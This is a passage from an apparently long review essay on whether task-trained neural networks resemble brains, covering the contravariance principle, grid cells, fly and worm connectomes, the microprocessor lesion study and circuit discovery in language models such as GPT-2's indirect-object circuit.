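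Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this idea the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can do it. They compare telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background with sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories. Many different networks could do the shape task, and they might have little in common. Their argument that a network trained on the photographs will resemble a brain goes roughly as follows:

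1. A brain and an artificial network can both do a hard task.
2. They belong to the same broad class of systems, such as networks that process an image in a series of layers.
3. Few systems in that class can do the task, and those few are alike in the ways that matter for doing it.
4. So the brain and the network are probably alike in those ways.

Cao and Yamins add that the task must be close to one that shaped the brain. They accept that ancestry or embryonic development may explain some of a brain's features, and they don't expect a trained network to share those.

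They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. If S(A) is the set of systems that can do A, this means

S(A) ⊆ S(B).

It follows that S(A) can't be larger than S(B), which Cao and Yamins admit is a tautology. But the systems in S(A) could still differ from one another. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that the degree of difference between solutions matters, rather than their number. Suppose five mechanisms lie along a line at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and a harder task rules out the three in the middle. The number of solutions falls from five to two, but the average distance between them rises from 4.4 to 10.

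The definition also can't rank most pairs of tasks. A network that recognises objects may be unable to navigate, and vice versa, so neither task counts as harder. The definition works best when researchers raise the standard on a single task, since every network that meets a standard of 80% accuracy also meets one of 70%. Vision models are a good test because they have become steadily better at one task, recognising objects.

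### Models trained to recognise objects

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues trained networks to categorise objects and compared them with the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise things. Signals pass through areas called V1, V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. The networks learned from labelled images and no brain data. The researchers then showed the same images to networks and monkeys, and used some of the images to fit each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of units in one layer:

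response ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

They tested the fitted weights on the remaining images. Late layers predicted IT best and intermediate layers predicted V4 best, and researchers later found that early layers matched V1. Networks that categorised objects better also tended to predict neural responses better. The networks predicted IT better than models given only the correct category of each object, so the steps from pixels to category seemed to matter as well as the answer. Yamins and DiCarlo set out this approach in 2016 under the name goal-driven modelling.

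Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested how far the trend continues by training over 600 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. They compared the models with recordings from all four areas, and compared the models' patterns of mistakes with those of primates. A score of 1 is the best that the noise in the data allows. If c is the computing power used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves that fitted their results were

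behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 ÷ c^0.06

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 ÷ c^0.16.

On these curves, increasing training from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations raises the behavioural match from 0.30 to 0.47, but the neural match only from 0.39 to 0.44. The neural curve levels off at 0.48. The behavioural curve approaches 1, but reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model.

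A network can thus come to make more of the same mistakes as a primate while its internal activity becomes hardly any more like the primate's. This counts against a strong version of the contravariance principle. The results fit a weaker version better, since training on handwritten digits, a much easier task, barely improved the match to the brain. The match also depended on the type of network. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, matched the brain fairly well before any training, so some of the resemblance came from their design. With enough data, other types caught up and levelled off at a similar point.

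Defenders of the principle can reasonably say that sorting still photographs is only part of what a visual system does, but Gokce and Schrimpf found the same plateau when they trained networks without category labels. If researchers can explain every mismatch by saying they chose the wrong task, the principle predicts nothing. To test it, they would have to name the right task before seeing the neural data.

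### A theorem about minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, state the principle mathematically. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, converts one layer's activity into the other's. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

Suppose one network has two units that compute x and y, and another has units that compute x + y and x − y. The networks are weakly aligned because a linear map can convert either pair into the other. But each network then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first network's output bends where x or y is zero, and the second's bends where x + y or x − y is zero. No linear map can move those bends, so the networks are no longer weakly aligned. Two networks can therefore stay weakly aligned through successive layers only if the units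 they use match one to one.

Yamins and Nayebi measure how hard a task is by the smallest number of units, m, that a layer must use to do it well enough. If the layer has d units and the two networks are weakly aligned both there and at the next layer, then

fraction of units that match ≥ m ÷ d.

A task that forces a layer to use at least 80 of its 100 units thus guarantees that 80% match. They also prove that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, alignment at the last layer almost always forces alignment in every earlier one. They conclude that resemblance between brains and artificial networks is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

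Real networks agree only approximately, so a version of the theorem allows for error. If e is the mismatch at the last layer and each step back through the network can multiply the error by up to L, then after k steps

fraction of units that match closely ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ ÷ [(1 − θ)²d],

where θ, between 0 and 1, sets how close a match has to be. With e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 1,000 and five steps, the guarantee is 99.9% if L is 1. If L is 2, the right-hand side is slightly below zero and guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated L for real networks. They also leave open whether brains are close to minimal, though they speculate that evolution favoured minimal brains because they save energy.

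The plateau at 0.48 suggests that the theorem's conditions don't hold for current models of vision, though it doesn't refute the theorem. The models may have redundant units, or their behaviour may still be too different from a primate's.

### When trained networks agree

The contravariance principle may also hold at one level of description and fail at another. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 networks trained on four tasks from neuroscience. Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves, so they can remember earlier inputs. On harder tasks, the networks' activity changed over time in more similar ways, but their weights differed more. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts this, because networks can carry out the same computation with their units reordered or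 rescaled, or with extra units they don't need. Such differences matter to a researcher who wants to know which connection to cut, even though they can be ignored when identifying the algorithm.

A task may also fix some features of a mechanism and leave others open. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between four rhythms of different speeds. The units for the theta rhythm were consistently largely separate from the rest, while the other three rhythms shared units in ways that varied between training runs.

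When trained networks all learn the same solution, the task may still allow others. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks from different starting points on a task with two noisy streams of numbers and a cue indicating which stream to add up. All 40 learned the same solution, which keeps the running total as a position along a line of nearly stable states.

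Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty for resembling one they had already trained:

loss = error on the task + λ × similarity to the earlier network

The new network learned to add up the right stream with oscillating activity that didn't settle along a line. The 40 networks had shared a solution because ordinary training favours simple ones. Cao and Yamins would expect such an easy task to have several solutions, but counting the solutions that ordinary training produced couldn't have shown this. A resemblance between a network and a brain is better evidence that the task matters, because evolution and the training of artificial networks probably don't share all the same biases.

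### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at any of the points of a regular triangular grid across the floor. Starting in 2018, several groups reported that similar units appear in neural networks trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. This looked like a striking case of a task determining a mechanism.

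Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres across. Most learned to do so with an error of less than 10 cm, but few developed grid cells, even though a network needed only one grid-like unit to be classed as having them.

The result depended on how the networks had to report their position. Grid cells didn't appear when the output was a pair of coordinates, or when each output unit responded most strongly at one place and gradually less further away. They appeared when each output unit also had a ring of suppression around its preferred place. One such output is a difference of two bell curves,

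output = A exp(−r² ÷ 2s²) − B exp(−r² ÷ 2t²),

where r is the distance from the preferred place and t, the width of the ring, is larger than s. With suitable values of A, B, s and t, training encourages each spot of activity to suppress others at a certain distance, so the spots tend to form a regular pattern. That distance depends on widths the researchers chose. Schaeffer and colleagues found that making the outputs wider spread the grid further apart, so the models could not predict the spacing found in a real animal. Real animals also have several sets of grid cells, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the next, whereas almost every trained network had only one.

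The output units were meant to represent place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in particular places. But real place cells fire over areas of different sizes, and many fire in more than one area. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the output units vary in these ways, the networks still tracked their position accurately but developed no grid cells.

Sorscher, Mel, Nayebi, Yamins and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". Under that theory, which Sorscher and colleagues set out in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, grid cells require outputs with a suppressive ring and units whose activity can't be negative. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact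 from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that researchers had inserted the grid cells by means unrelated to path integration.

The two sides still disagree about how reliable the effect is. In 1,086 runs within the range where the theory allows grids, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found only one that did as well as the particular output used in earlier models. Two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did worse. Sorscher and colleagues have a good defence of their theory, but even if it is right about when grid cells appear, its conditions include more than path integration, so it doesn't support the claim that path integration by itself produces them.

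Cao and Yamins could accept this, since path integration may be too easy a task to require a particular solution. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete themselves call it insufficiently constraining and suggest further requirements, such as storing a very large number of positions and correcting errors. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), some of the same critics proposed a richer training objective that did produce grid cells with several spacings. The fuller description of the task apparently helped, but the researchers chose it knowing what grid cells look like. The result would be more convincing if the same objective predicted a type of cell that nobody had yet recorded.

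The dispute also raised a doubt about the regression used to compare models with brains. Networks with few grid cells had predicted recordings from one mouse almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggest that networks with more varied activity may predict better because they give the regression more patterns to combine. Their evidence was preliminary, though two other groups then found similar results for vision in macaques and hearing in people. Yamins and Nayebi reply that variety alone wouldn't explain why early, middle and late layers of a network match brain areas in the right order.

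### A fly's wiring and a motion task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used another source of constraints, the fruit fly's wiring diagram. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, they modeled the fly's motion pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram gave the number of synapses between neurons, and other data showed whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The wiring diagram didn't show how quickly each neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse.

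Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. Without the wiring diagram, they would have had more than a million to determine. They trained 50 versions of the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity, and compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies.

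Some neurons in the fly respond more strongly when light increases (ON) and others when it decreases (OFF). Together, the ten models predicted the right preference for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established. The best single model got 30 right. The models also predicted that neurons called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion, while the neurons that feed into them do not.

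To find out what the wiring and the task each contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues took away one kind of information at a time:

| Information in the model | ON or OFF preference | Whether T4 and T5 detect direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and task training | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random settings, no task training | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Task training, connections and their signs, no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
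| Task training, only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The wiring and the signs of the connections were thus enough to predict whether a neuron prefers light or dark. Finding settings that detect motion required the task, because a T4 neuron depends on inhibition arriving at the right moment. Getting the preferred direction right required the synapse counts. A task as simple as detecting motion was useful because the wiring had already ruled out most alternatives.

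This approach should work best when each neuron has few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by building artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trying to predict their activity from their wiring and the task. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present, but 0.38 when 80% were. When they also supplied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was.

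Even in the fly, the wiring and the task left more than one possible mechanism. T4c, a type of T4 neuron, responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in some of the 50 models, but in some it responded to downward motion, and in others it didn't detect direction. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct models did only slightly better. The upward and downward models also made opposite predictions about whether two other types of neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, prefer light or dark. By recording from T4c alone, an experimenter could choose between these models and infer which of the two Mi4 and Mi9 each prefer.

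Lappalainen and colleagues chose a circuit whose function researchers already knew. When a circuit's function is unknown, researchers may be able to infer it from the wiring. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the wiring of the same part of the fly's brain to predict that six other cell types help the fly see shapes. Seung made this prediction from the structure, without training a model on a task, and experimenters can test it by recording from those cells.

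### What to combine with a task

Cao and Yamins advise neuroscientists to use difficult, natural tasks, because a simplified one may have too many solutions. This is good advice for someone comparing a monkey's brain with a trained network, since nobody has a complete wiring diagram of the brain to narrow the options. For small, well-mapped circuits like the fly's, researchers could instead use a simpler task and rule out most of the solutions from the anatomy. Cao and Yamins allow for something similar when they say that a simple task can still be informative if the network is only just large enough to do it.

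With either approach, researchers have to say exactly what counts as doing the task. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of neurons that could keep a wiring-based model of walking going. When success meant that the motor neurons had to reach a certain average level of rhythmic activity, the best set had 155 neurons. When it meant that at least half of the motor neurons that normally oscillate had to keep doing so, the best set had 149. The search wasn't allowed to remove most of these neurons, so they were in both sets. Of the 11 removable neurons that it kept in at least one set, only three were in both. Both criteria are reasonable definitions of a walking rhythm, so defining the task only as "walking" would not have settled which neurons to look for.

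## Whether a system can be understood from its parts alone

Lappalainen and colleagues needed both a wiring diagram and a task to predict what the fly's neurons do. With a complete enough record of the parts, researchers might hope to do without the task. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, made fun of a similar hope among cell biologists by imagining how they would repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that the music stopped without a long metal rod and name it the Most Important Component. A rival would find radios that needed a graphite object instead, and a third researcher would discover the switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (Presumably the two objects are aerials for different wavebands.)

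The biologists would eventually catalogue every component and connection, and could replace any component that had visibly burnt out. But if several components were out of tune, the biologists could not detect it from the components' appearance or wiring. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman could fix the radio because engineers describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language, which biologists lacked.

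### Three games on a simulated chip

Lazebnik's experiment was imaginary, but Jonas and Kording (2017) did something similar in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's home games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the voltage on every wire. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each.

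Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending numbers from its registers, which are small temporary stores, to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders. The simplest kind adds two binary digits, a and b:

sum digit = a XOR b

carried digit = a AND b

A few transistors carry out each of these logical operations. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead towards this description.

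"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" starts with a processor's wiring diagram. A program sorted the transistors by their connections and found several types, including some that store information and others that control access to the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal how the processor works.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports lesion experiments that forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games could still draw its first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two games and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors in the last group do simple jobs such as adding. A neuroscientist might still call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", because a transistor could seem specific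 to Donkey Kong if the other games don't need its job while starting up.

Neuroscientists plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike and compared the rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five published examples is directly involved in setting it. They probably seemed tuned because their activity and the screen's brightness both changed between stages of the game.

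Local field potentials record the combined activity of many neurons in one area. The chip's equivalent, the average switching in each region, looked quite like a recording from a brain. Different regions had their own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation, though some neuroscientists would take such rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate. The transistors also resembled neurons in that most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how many would switch on together.

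### Signals between regions

To find out which regions influence which, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality. This method compares two ways of predicting a signal y. The first uses only the signal's own past:

y(t) ≈ a₁y(t − 1) + a₂y(t − 2) + …

The second is fitted afresh and adds the past of another signal, x:

y(t) ≈ a₁y(t − 1) + a₂y(t − 2) + … + b₁x(t − 1) + b₂x(t − 2) + …

A signal x is said to Granger-cause y if the past values of x and y together predict y better than the past values of y alone. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied this test to a simulated processor running video games. The test correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that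 work independently.

Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all the transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders as a mixture of six signals. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real parts of the design, but knowing about them reveals little about how the chip carries out an instruction.

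Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods would have fallen short however much data they had. The study is convincing about each analysis by itself, but less informative about what a laboratory could achieve by following up the results, since nobody tried, for instance, stopping the clock. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been much more useful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also said they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some.

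### Whether the test was fair

Krakauer and colleagues objected that nobody was playing the games. Ten seconds of a game starting up by itself is at best a fragment of behaviour, and they doubted that even a recording of a complete game would help someone without a hypothesis about it. They recommended starting as an engineer copying the machine might, by studying how objects move on the screen, how players score points and what the joystick does, and then asking how the chip makes all this happen.

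Jonas and Kording acknowledged that the behaviour they studied was passive. Their simulator was too slow for anyone to play a game for long, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware. To support their objection, Krakauer and colleagues would have to show that people who had analysed the games could find the registers or adders in the same data.

This might be harder than they suggest, because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program, and the same processor runs all three games. Someone who had studied the game might well find where the program stores the player's position, but they could watch Donkey Kong for a long time without realising that the processor's own task is to carry out whatever instructions it receives. Task analysis would help explain the processor only if the researcher analysed the processor's task rather than the game's.

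Another objection is that a chip isn't a brain. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than transistors do, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. Critics would need to identify a difference that explains why a particular method failed, then show that the method works on a more brain-like system whose design they already know.

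How much a system's parts reveal about it may depend on how specialised they are. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain has parts that are much more specialised than the processor's, so damage to one area of a brain may reveal more than damage to a transistor that every program uses. Researchers could test this on artificial networks built to follow a known algorithm, some with specialised parts and some without.

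### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of the connections between them in 1986. In 2011 the researcher Dalrymple, who was trying to simulate the worm's nervous system, wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still unsolved in 2020. It was still unsolved in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025).

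In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel between its neurons. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. Many pairs with a direct connection showed no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly when the wiring suggested they would hardly respond.

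Randi and colleagues also simulated the responses using the wiring diagram and estimates of which connections excite and which inhibit. They compared the simulation with the measurements using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average. R² was below zero. Fitting the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measurements helped, but agreement was still poor.

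A wiring diagram doesn't show everything a neuron releases. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules. Neuropeptides can also drift to neurons that the releasing neuron isn't connected to. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms whose neurons have trouble releasing neuropeptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since provided a draft map of this "wireless" signalling.

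More recent work has found the wiring diagram more informative. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes a model from the same laboratory that could send signals only along the worm's real connections. The researchers trained it on some of the measured responses, and it predicted others, including responses between neurons with no direct connection. The model did poorly when they scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction. The wiring evidently contains a lot of information about how signals travel, but the researchers needed measurements of activity to extract it.

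Predicting how neurons respond to light is far from explaining how a worm finds food. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* says that existing datasets are too small to model the worm's whole nervous system, and that the wiring, gene expression and activity data come from different animals.

Producing the right behaviour would not show that such a model was correct. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly. They fed a random mixture of readings from 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a real fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

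Brunton and colleagues call the result biologically meaningless. The trained network did all the learning, and they say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system. This is why the scrambled-wiring test in the other study matters. If the model had predicted responses equally well with the wrong connections, we could have learned nothing about the right ones from its success.

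### When an intervention misleads

Jonas and Kording had complete access to their chip, as researchers do to an artificial network, so access alone isn't enough to understand a system. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that machine-learning researchers who borrow neuroscience's tools are running into its problems too, and describes two kinds of illusion.

In a localization illusion, an intervention makes a part look responsible for something that it doesn't normally do. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a case of this kind in 2023. Suppose a tiny network receives a number x and has to output the same number. It has three units:

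A = x, B = 0, C = x

output = 2B + C

Unit A follows the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit B is connected but always silent. C does all the work.

Now suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores the number along a direction that combines A and B equally. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, then copies the activity along that direction from the second run into the first. This raises A + B from 1 to 5 but leaves A − B at 1, so A becomes 3 and B becomes 2. C is still 1. The output is now

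2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The intervention worked perfectly because it used the information in A to activate B, which the network never does on its own. The researcher could discover the mistake by setting A and B to zero in an ordinary run, which changes nothing, and then setting C to zero, which changes the output to 0.

The same network shows why a successful edit is weak evidence of where information is stored. A developer who wanted it to answer 5 when given 1 could make B equal to 2x and leave C alone, although this would also change its answers to other inputs. Real models can behave similarly, as in the 2023 study of fact editing by Peter Hase and colleagues mentioned earlier. As The Transmitter points out, people can change a network's output in specific ways by altering weights outside the part that seemed responsible. In 2024, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch raised the reverse problem, questioning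 whether a successful edit shows where the information was.

An interpretability illusion occurs when a simplified description fits a network's behaviour on familiar data but fails on new data. Drori's pronoun circuit is an example, since its rule worked only when the two people in a sentence had different genders. Jonas and Kording's six signals might have had the same weakness, because they came from a single game starting up.

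Such mistakes are easier to expose in artificial networks than in brains, but researchers have to think of the right check before they can run it. A perfect result from the first intervention gives them little reason to look for another.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even with perfect access to a large network, researchers may not be able to search it thoroughly. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of neurons, and any of them might be the circuit they want. Some problems with many possibilities are still easy to solve. A computer can sort 100 names instantly, even though there are far more than 10³⁰ ways to order them. Whether circuit search has a similar shortcut is a mathematical question.

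Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, answered it for many kinds of search in multilayer perceptrons. Suppose M is the network, x is an input and C is a circuit of at most u neurons. The local version of the problem asks for a circuit that gives the right answer to one input when everything else is removed:

C(x) = M(x)

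This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no method can find one quickly in every network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem belongs to a class believed to be even harder. Even checking a proposed circuit can be difficult, because 40 yes-or-no inputs have about a trillion combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains interpretability illusions, where researchers test a circuit on a limited set of examples and then expect it to hold for every input.

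Other questions vary greatly in difficulty:

| What the researcher wants to find out about a network | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Whether removing some small set of neurons changes the answer to an input | NP-complete |
| Whether patching some small set of neurons is enough to carry over an answer | NP-complete |
| Whether the answer survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group | Hard in general, manageable if the group is small |
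| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Quick |
| A circuit that works for an input, and one neuron it can't do without | Quick |

Keeping the network shallow or looking only for a small circuit doesn't generally make the hard questions easier. Under standard assumptions, researchers also can't rely on a fast method to find a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

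The last question in the table is quick to answer because it requires much less. A researcher can start with the whole network, which works, and remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes. The circuit just before that change works and needs the neuron whose removal caused it, but may still contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues say that a popular automated method, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, is well suited to finding circuits like this. That would explain why such methods often produce useful circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

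### What the proofs leave possible

These worst-case results imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but training might never produce those networks. Programmers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The local version of circuit search can be translated into that problem, so existing programs might be able to do the search. Researchers may also accept a circuit that isn't the smallest, or a guarantee that covers only a limited range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

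Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are unusually easy to search, because current methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. This is suggestive, but the methods could be at fault. The paper's proofs also apply only to neuron-by-neuron searches, including those in transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons. A search among a few larger components could be much easier.

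*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) concludes that, under certain assumptions, no procedure can solve the general problem of reverse engineering a circuit. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which says that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, so it doesn't directly limit what people can learn about a network of fixed size. The paper also identifies systems that researchers can reverse engineer once they have specified the behaviour they want.

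Because finding a circuit differs from checking one, researchers have a practical reason to think about the task first. Someone who suspects that a network adds two digits and carries can quickly search for neurons that are active only when there is something to carry. Without such an idea, they might have to search through subsets of neurons without knowing what to look for. But this kind of quick search would also have picked out the chip's "brightness" transistors, so the researcher still has to intervene on the neurons it finds, in more than one way.

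## Whether human task names match the parts of a language model

Language models are trained to predict text, so their components may not match the tasks that people have names for. A model might use the same components for tasks that people consider unrelated, or different components for sentences that people count as the same task. Most circuit research assumes some match, because it starts with a named task, such as adding or choosing a pronoun, and looks for the components responsible. For example, searching for neurons that handle carrying in addition assumes that the network carries, or at least that it has separate components for addition.

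### The indirect-object circuit, step by step

The best-known circuit found in this way identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task partly because it has a simple solution. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can list the names (Mary, John, John), drop any name that appears twice and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

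Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They measured how much each of the model's 144 attention heads directly affected the choice between the two names. They used path patching, which replaces what a head sends to one destination and leaves its other connections unchanged. The replacement activity came from running the model on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so it contained nothing that favoured Mary or John.

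Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them raised the score of the right name and attended strongly to Mary, so Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For the three heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

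They then patched the connections into the name movers to find out why these attend to Mary rather than John, and traced this to four earlier heads. Patching those four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so they evidently steer attention away from the repeated name. Going back one more step, they found heads that detect the repetition. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first. Two others are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John". These detectors mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

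The finished circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all the other heads with averages and compared the model's scores for the two names. Mary's lead was 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. This held for heads chosen at random and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the two scores differed by up to 3.09. Earlier, they had found that knocking out all the name movers reduced Mary's lead by only 5% because other heads took over, so they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

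Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. A model that relies on repetition should make more mistakes when both names appear twice, so they added a sentence saying that Mary had a good day. GPT-2 small then gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but it does show that "indirect object identification" describes the sentences they wrote better than it describes what the heads do. Mary is the indirect object with or without the extra sentence, whereas these heads mostly find the name that hasn't been repeated.

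### Six tasks in five models

Because Wang and colleagues studied only one task, they couldn't tell which heads were specific to it and which the model needs for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying indirect objects, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering science questions from the easy and hard parts of the ARC benchmark.

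Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they used two methods that estimate the results. Both compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, and give each part of the model a score:

score = change in the part's activity × sensitivity of the answer to that activity

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the sensitivity over several steps between the two prompts. RelP (relevance patching) calculates it in one pass with modified rules. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, then with individual MLP neurons.

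A consistent circuit should contain most of the parts that matter for any one example. Averaged over examples,

reuse = parts in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit ÷ parts in the example's circuit.

A specific circuit should matter more to its own task than other circuits do:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

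| Parts and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

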